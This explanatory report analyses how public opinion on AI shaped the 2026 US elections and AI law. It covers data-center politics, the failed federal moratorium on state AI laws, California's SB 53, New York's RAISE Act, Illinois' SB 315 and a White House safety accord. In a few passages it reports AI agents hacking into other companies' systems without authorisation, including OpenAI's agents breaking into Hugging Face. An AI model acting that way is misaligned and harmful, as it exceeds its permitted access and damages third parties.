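| Aaron Flint, Montana | Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Laurie Buckhout, North Carolina | Republican | Leading the Future | Lost |
| Jared Moskowitz, Florida | Democrat | Leading the Future | Won |
| Rhett Marques, Alabama | Republican | Public First | Lost |
| Pete Ricketts, Nebraska | Republican | Public First | Won |
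| Manny Rutinel, Colorado | Democrat | Public First | Won |

Six of the seven results fit the pattern of Democrats winning and Republicans losing, and five fit the pattern of Public First's candidates winning and Leading the Future's losing. Seven races aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, mainly because most of the candidates Leading the Future helped in close races were Republicans. Few voters would have known which network had paid for an ad anyway.

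The exit poll has a similar problem. In Pew's October poll, supporters of Democrats already gave AI more weight than supporters of Republicans did, so many of the voters who told exit pollsters that AI and data centers mattered would have voted for the Democrat anyway.

### What the August survey can show

Survey researchers tried to allow for this in an article in The Conversation. Among the opponents of local data centers in their August survey, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican, a lead of 23 points. Some of that lead exists because Democrats were more likely to oppose data centers (76%) than independents (67%) or Republicans (52%). If the three groups were equal in size, Democrats would make up 39% of opponents and Republicans 27%. Democratic candidates would then lead by 12 points if all partisans backed their own party and independents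 split evenly.

A regression can remove this part of the difference. It estimates something like

Support for the Democrat = a + b × (opposes data centers) + c × (party) + d × (ideology) + e × (demographics)

The researchers found that opposition to data centers was still associated with support for Democrats among people of the same party, ideology and background. The number that measures this association, b, was positive, but their article doesn't give its size.

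That still doesn't show that one caused the other, because people who look alike in the survey may differ in something the regression didn't control for. In a hypothetical group of independents, views on data centers have no effect on votes, but people who are angry about prices vote Democratic 60% of the time and the rest do so 40% of the time. If 70% of data center opponents are angry about prices but only 40% of the others are, 54% of the opponents will vote Democratic, compared with 48% of the others. A regression that didn't control for anger about prices would show a six-point gap, even though the true effect is zero.

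Some voters may have turned against data centers because a candidate they already supported did, as Gabriel Lenz's research would predict. A survey taken at a single time can't distinguish these voters from people who chose the candidate for opposing data centers.

### Designs that could find an effect

Interviewing the same people repeatedly would help show whether they turned against data centers before they switched parties. Researchers could record each person's preferred party in 2025, before opposition to data centers surged, and see whether people who later turned against data centers were more likely to switch to the Democrats than similar people who didn't turn against data centers.

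Official results offer another way. Researchers could compare precincts near a proposed data center with similar precincts farther away, before and after the proposal. Suppose the Republican share fell from 55% to 45% near the sites and from 54% to 46% elsewhere. The estimated effect is

(45 − 55) − (46 − 54) = −2 points

The eight-point drop elsewhere reflects prices, the war and everything else that hurt Republicans across the state. The method assumes that the vote would have shifted by the same amount in both kinds of precinct without the data centers, which is doubtful if companies choose places that are already changing. Precincts near sites that companies considered but dropped for technical reasons would make a good comparison. The method would also miss any effect of statewide advertising, because the ads reached both groups of precincts.

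An experiment would provide the most convincing evidence. A campaign could pick half of its target precincts at random, mail voters there a leaflet about the incumbent's record on data centers, and compare the official results in the two halves. With enough precincts, prices and party loyalty would be about equal in both. The experiment would measure the effect of the leaflet, not of everything voters had heard about AI, but a candidate needs to know the leaflet's effect when deciding what to campaign on.

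A two-point effect would decide only races closer than two points. According to Miller and colleagues, Democrats won almost every statewide race in Texas, including those for offices with little say over data centers. If Abbott did about as badly as the other Republicans, his record on data centers probably lost him few votes. If he did several points worse, that record may have mattered, although voters may also have been reacting to the many other decisions he made during his long time as governor.

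### How each side reads the result

Supporters of regulation say voters punished politicians for their ties to the AI industry. Carson, Public First's co-founder, called the results a "crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Bores told Miller and colleagues that an alliance with the worst parts of the industry was "kryptonite for a campaign". Both have an interest in this explanation, but some Republicans partly agree. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said that AI and data centers had been a factor and that the party's message about beating China had failed where it was most needed.

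Kovacevich gave the opposite view to Nazzaro and Frazin. He called the election a referendum on Trump and the economy, and described the attempt to make it about AI as "wish-casting". He also has an interest, as the head of a technology trade group, but his explanation requires fewer assumptions, because prices, the war and an unpopular president can account for a Democratic sweep without AI.

A third account, from the Republican energy strategist Chris Johnson, fits the polls better than the other two. He said that data centers became part of the argument about affordability, especially energy prices, though they were not the most salient issue. Voters angry about their bills could blame a particular data center and the politicians who had given its owners a tax break. If Johnson is right, it may not be possible to separate votes about AI from votes about prices, because many voters saw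 data centers as a reason prices were high.

Incumbents preparing for 2028 can be cautious without knowing whether AI decided any races in 2026. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for a progressive advocacy group, told Bloomberg that members of Congress would now fear voters on this issue much more than they fear the industry's money. He may be overstating it, but Graham's loss despite the industry's help gives members less reason to think that help will protect them.

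## Has public pressure changed AI law?

Public pressure helped stop Congress from blocking state AI laws in 2025, and it gave at least two governors a reason to sign AI safety laws. It has had much less influence on what those laws require. California and New York dropped some popular requirements from their bills before the governors signed them. Congress had not passed a general AI safety law by early December 2026.

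A decision that matches the polls may have had other causes, so the best evidence of public influence is a politician changing position despite some disadvantage to themselves. Politicians' explanations also help, but few politicians admit to following polls or donors.

### How the Senate came to vote 99 to 1

In May 2025, the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. The Senate's version let states keep enforcing AI laws only if they gave up federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

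Few voters supported the moratorium, though most weren't following it. In May, Common Sense Media found that 59% of voters opposed it, including Republicans by 50% to 31%. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* reports a June poll of 763 people who had voted in 2024. Asked about the moratorium in one neutral sentence, 55% opposed it, 18% supported it and 27% weren't sure. According to the institute, Americans didn't know about the provision when the House passed it. In the May poll, 52% said the moratorium made them less likely to support the whole budget bill, but many of them had probably first heard of it from the pollster.

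The 99 to 1 vote makes Senate opposition look stronger than it had been. Removing the provision took a simple majority, and Democrats held 47 seats, so they needed only four Republicans. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, counted four senators opposed, apparently all Republicans, before the final weekend. Once the moratorium was going to lose, its supporters had little reason to vote for something unpopular, and even its author, Senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

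Both sides were therefore competing for a handful of Republican senators, and both had powerful allies. The moratorium was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). Google and OpenAI also wanted Congress to take AI regulation away from the states. The moratorium's opponents included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and organizations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

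Some ordinary voters did take part. AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban* describes how the conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's show and told viewers to call their senators. He also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral. Common Sense Media's *More than 60,000 Americans Urge the U.S. Senate to Let States Enforce* describes a public appeal to senators. Sixty thousand people is an average of 1,200 per state, or about 0.04% of those who voted in 2024. That is far too few to swing most elections, but that many people who care about an issue can still fill a senator's phone lines for a week.

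Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee had agreed with Cruz to cut the ban to five years, according to The Star's *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). A day later she publicly abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the provision. Blackburn told the Senate that the states had passed laws protecting children and copyright from AI, but Congress had failed to do so. Five weeks later she announced her run for governor, so she had more reason than most senators to care about state powers and what Tennessee Republicans thought.

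Others explain the vote differently. Gundani (2025) attributes it largely to federalism, since states were already acting on privacy and voice cloning and senators were reluctant to undercut them. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told AP that Republicans' hostility to Big Tech had made the difference.

Both accounts leave room for public opinion. Governors defend their own powers whether or not voters are interested, but the Republican governor of Arkansas, Sarah Huckabee Sanders, celebrated the vote as a way to protect children, an argument aimed at voters. Most likely, state officials and conservative activists persuaded the senators, and the polls made it safe for senators to listen to them. A senator who voted to remove the moratorium risked annoying technology companies and some of Trump's advisers, but hardly any voters.

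### Later attempts to override the states

Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025 through the yearly military spending bill. A majority of voters opposed that too, and Congress left preemption out of the bill. On December 11, President Trump signed an executive order instead. An executive order directs federal agencies but can't repeal a state law. This one created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

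Members of both parties opposed the order. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, insisted that his state would keep regulating AI, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). The roundup also reports that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would not target state laws on children's online safety.

By the spring of 2026, the Commerce Department's list of objectionable state laws and several other parts of the plan had stalled, according to the National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the agency has no such power.

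Federal pressure may have worked better on individual states. Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law in May 2026 with a weaker one based mainly on notifying people. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the lawsuits and the change. But businesses in Colorado had complained about the original law for two years, so the state might have rewritten it anyway.

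Utah is a clearer case. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes a bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, that would have made large AI developers publish safety plans and report incidents. It passed a House committee with no votes against. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died in that chamber. In the June primary for the state senate, Fiefia beat a sitting Republican senator with 69.5% of the vote. Nobody has shown that his position on AI won him the primary, but defying the White House on it clearly didn't prevent him from winning.

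In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte of California and Democrat Lori Trahan of Massachusetts tried to combine preemption with safety rules. The draft they published in June 2026 would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against such an override. The bill that Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act, was narrower. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

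On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan released a revised outline that would make the federal law a minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts this among a series of setbacks for the industry. The timing suggests that the election changed the bill, since Trahan no longer needed to offer Republicans as much once her party was about to control the House. Most voters, however, had been voting on prices and the war.

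### California: a veto, then a law

California's SB 1047 had majority support in 2024 when pollsters presented both sides. David Binder Research found higher support, with 77% of likely voters in favor, and 82% after they heard the main provisions. In the same poll, 61% called AI safety rules a very important priority for the state. Respondents rated the importance of these rules without ranking them against other priorities, and the AI Policy Institute, which also polled on the bill, acknowledged at the time that AI was less salient than other political issues.

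Voters were less sure that regulation should come from the state. When the institute asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, 47% said yes and 34% preferred to leave it to the federal government. Rosenblatt's poll, which gave respondents only the opponents' arguments, found 51% for federal action and 25% for state action. A governor could cite this doubt to defend a veto of the bill.

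The first version of SB 1047 would have made developers test their most powerful models before release and determine that the models lacked dangerous capabilities, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. The legislature passed an amended version by a wide margin. But 165 companies and organizations registered opposition, and prominent California Democrats, including Nancy Pelosi, also opposed it.

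In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave policy reasons and didn't mention public opinion. He wrote that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for whether a system was used for anything risky. He also mentioned that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He took care not to sound like an opponent of regulation, agreeing that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe and promising to work on another law.

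A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. Large majorities wanted regulation both times, so public support doesn't account for why he vetoed one bill and signed the other. Both the bill and the opposition to it had changed. Wiener based SB 53 on a report that Newsom had commissioned, and dropped the liability rules that companies had fought hardest. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that Anthropic endorsed it and Meta called it a positive step, while the state Chamber of Commerce and TechNet remained opposed.

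Public opinion may have made a second veto less attractive. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* argued before the signing that most of Newsom's Democratic constituents distrusted AI companies, and that standing up to Big Tech could help him if he ran for president in 2028. In the same article, Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media described the opposing pressure: "He needs money from the tech industry." A weak law let Newsom satisfy both voters and the industry. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as both a safety measure and a boost to innovation.

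### New York: the governor's rewrite

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. *NEW POLL* (Shelter, 2025) reported that 84% of 1,002 registered voters in the state supported the act and 8% opposed it, and that 64% would be more likely to vote for a candidate who supported it. The article was sponsored content, and its figures are close to upper limits on the act's support and its effect on votes. The 64% figure is less believable than the 84%, because few Americans mentioned AI when AP-NORC asked about government priorities that December.

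Governor Kathy Hochul waited until December to propose replacing the text of New York's AI bill with language almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The next day, a group of New York parents wrote to ask her to sign the original. Some of them had lost children to what they described as the harms of chatbots and social media. In the letter, published by the Tech Oversight Project (2025), they said some of the world's largest AI companies were lobbying aggressively against the bill. On December 19, Hochul agreed to sign the bill in return for a rewrite that kept most of her version.

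Governor Hochul wrote in her approval message that the bill would have imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (Berman and Oberfield, 2025, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI*). In public, however, she wrote that the federal government didn't care about protecting people from AI and that she did. She was facing re-election the following year. She evidently thought that voters would like an AI safety law and that few would ask how it differed from the bill the legislature had passed.

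The sponsors won back some concessions in the last week of negotiations. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Hochul first treated her proposal as a best offer. She then accepted a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious incidents, instead of California's 15 days, and a new state office to oversee developers. The parents' letter arrived during those negotiations, but so did objections from the bill's sponsors, who could bargain with votes in the legislature. The public record doesn't show which of them changed her position.

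### What the two states took out

California's and New York's laws both lost some of their strictest provisions before the governors signed them.

| Law | Provision | Earlier version | Law as agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Outside audits | Required | Removed |
| California's SB 53 | Theft or tampering with a model's core code | Report it if it could create a safety risk | Report it only if someone dies or is injured |
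| California's SB 53 | Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | Unsafe models | Companies may not release them | Companies must give a warning in their safety plans |
| New York's RAISE Act | Companies covered | Based on spending on computing | Based on revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | Highest fine for repeat violations | $30 million | $3 million |

Testing models before release has the most robust public support of any AI policy, but neither state's law lets officials stop a company from releasing a model that fails a test. New York's change to which companies its law covers also matters, because a startup can raise billions of dollars and train a powerful model before it earns much revenue.

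It is hard to find out who asked for the changes in California. Much of the weakening happened in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which deliberates in secret, and in a round of amendments a week later. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, in the San Francisco Public Press, reports that Wiener's office said it was unable to answer when asked who was behind particular edits. This is quiet politics in Culpepper's sense. Voters supported an AI safety law, but hardly any could have known that a committee was removing the audits.

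Not every late change helped the companies. An earlier version of SB 53 defined a catastrophe as an event that killed or injured more than 100 people. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan questioned that number at a public hearing, and the final law uses 50.

A weaker bill can still be a gain for its supporters, since SB 1047's stricter rules never took effect. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which sponsored SB 53, told the San Francisco Public Press that published plans and incident reports would provide the evidence for later laws. Alex Bores made a similar case for the RAISE Act, saying New York had proved that California's law was a first step that other states could go beyond.

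### Illinois adds audits

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws but also requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that neither of the other two states requires such audits. The firm also notes that developers may follow a federal standard instead of the Illinois rules only if that standard requires audits at least as rigorous.

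A company with a poor safety plan can pass the audits and still release a dangerous model, because auditors check whether the company has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, who helped shape the bill, explained this limit in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026).

No member of the Illinois House voted against SB 315, and only five senators did, all Republicans. Puck's national poll that month showed that AI was a very low priority for the public. Opposition was weak mainly because OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, although TechNet objected that auditors would have no agreed standards to apply. OpenAI's representative told a state senate committee that matching laws in Illinois, California and New York could help set a national direction. A company that expects regulation anyway can follow three similar state laws more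 easily than three different ones.

The sponsors gave other reasons. Daniel Didech, who led the bill in the House, cited an attack on a town's water utility in which he said criminals had used AI, and what he called the first AI-inspired mass shooting. Mary Edly-Allen, the Senate sponsor, said Illinois would not wait for Congress.

### Congress waits and the White House signs an accord

Congress had several bills to choose from in 2026 but agreed on none before the midterms. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for a committee to take up the FRONTIER Act in September and add rules on containing AI systems. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) links Subramanyam's proposal to an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company, Hugging Face. The House recessed in September without passing the act.

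At the end of that month, after three weeks of headlines about human extinction, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) judged that the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Electricity costs are a small part of the AI debate, but the part closest to the cost of living, which mattered far more to voters than AI.

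On September 29, five weeks before the election, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that build the most advanced models agreed to

- monitor what the models can do, including whether they hack into systems without permission
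- have an internal team check that the monitoring works
- hire an outside auditor or evaluator
- have a committee of the board oversee all of this.

The accord lists no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it. Some of the companies were already taking these steps or had promised to. According to the text, it may "make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

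Public opinion probably influenced the timing of the accord. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* describes the White House meeting as an attempt to address Americans' fears about AI. Earlier in the month, Trump had dismissed the campaign for limits on AI as a conspiracy, so even a voluntary accord was a change. It gave Republican candidates something to mention when voters asked about AI, without requiring companies to give up anything they wanted to keep.

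Security concerns had begun to influence the White House before voters did. In May, after previews of Anthropic's Mythos model raised fears about hacking, officials considered requiring companies to get government clearance before releasing some advanced models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, compared the idea to approving new drugs. The requirement would have been stricter than any of the three state laws, and there was no public campaign for it at the time. The accord's clause on unauthorized hacking also follows incidents that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed.

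### Delays in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to impose binding rules on the few companies that develop the most powerful AI models. After winning the election, the Labour government mentioned such legislation in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the year, but then postponed the bill. The Guardian reported in 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration, and later that they preferred to wait for a broader bill that would also cover copyright.

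The British public had become keener on regulation in the meantime. In a survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% about two years earlier. But the cost of living was still the most common concern, and no large party was attacking the government for being slow on AI. Labour had a large majority in the House of Commons, which usually lets a government pass what it wants, but it chose to use that majority on other things. Veto points like America's therefore can't explain the British delay.

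The European Union already has a comprehensive law, the AI Act of 2024, and has postponed parts of it. Rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, saying that the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Large European companies had also campaigned for a pause.

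A Eurobarometer survey published that February had found that 84% of Europeans thought AI at work needed careful management to protect privacy and ensure transparency. The postponed rules on hiring had roughly the same purpose. Few voters would have noticed the delay, because it postponed a protection that nobody had used yet. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which cover catastrophic risks, took effect on schedule in August 2025.

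### Why some bills passed and others failed

Most people wanted more AI regulation throughout this period, so the level of public support can't explain why California rejected one bill and passed another, or why Illinois kept the audits that California removed.

Divisions among AI companies match the outcomes of state bills better than public opinion does. Most large developers opposed SB 1047, and Newsom vetoed it. They were split over SB 53, which became law after amendments, and two of the most important developers backed SB 315, which passed almost without opposition. But industry support doesn't explain everything, since the moratorium on state AI laws failed even though Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft backed it. Companies may also have supported the state bills partly because they expected the public to demand something stricter after an accident, in which case public opinion had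 some effect through the companies' lobbying.

The best explanation for why preemption failed is that state officials were defending their own powers. This motive united Republican governors with Democratic attorneys general who agreed on little else about technology. But officials who want to keep the power to regulate AI don't necessarily want to use it, and this motive doesn't explain why three states passed safety laws while others didn't.

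Child-safety groups have had the most visible effect on the text of federal proposals. Blackburn and Cruz's compromise would have let states keep some child-safety laws. After Sacks made a similar exception to the executive order, the FRONTIER Act included a clause preserving state protections for minors. Companies that want one national rulebook have no obvious reason to ask for these exceptions, but politicians do, since 93% of voters told Common Sense Media they were concerned about children seeing highly sexualized AI content. The exceptions are probably the best example of public opinion changing a proposal's text.

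The same groups have also backed laws on catastrophic risk. More than 20 technology and youth-safety organizations supported SB 53, and bereaved parents supported the RAISE Act, although neither law is mainly about children. Their support made it harder for opponents to describe the bills as science fiction. But exempting child-safety laws from federal preemption can make preemption easier to pass, because it removes the objections of the opponents who attract the most public sympathy, while state laws on advanced models could still be overridden.

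Security incidents, such as a model breaking into another company's computers, seem to affect officials directly rather than through public opinion. The share of people worried about AI hardly moved in 2026 after the incidents became public, yet the incidents led to new proposals from Subramanyam, the Illinois sponsors and the White House.

### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act will lapse if the outgoing Congress doesn't pass it by January 3, 2027. In these last weeks, Congress's main effort on AI concerns chips. Members of both parties want stricter export controls in the yearly defense bill after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

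Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Londono (2026), writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the veto leaves room only for light regulation. Cato favors light regulation, but the vote counts support its prediction.

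Without the president's approval, the new majority can refuse to pass preemption, and its committee chairs can call executives to testify and demand documents. Several chairs have already promised to investigate AI companies. It is less clear what the majority will do about legislation. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one because it would take over part of their work. Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint committee of both chambers.

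States may move faster. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in November, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back in Utah. At a Washington conference on December 1, he opposed a three-year freeze on state laws. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, the industry's representative on the panel, said that companies cared less about preemption itself than about having one consistent set of rules. If more states copy the Illinois law, companies could get consistent rules without Congress, but those rules would include yearly audits.
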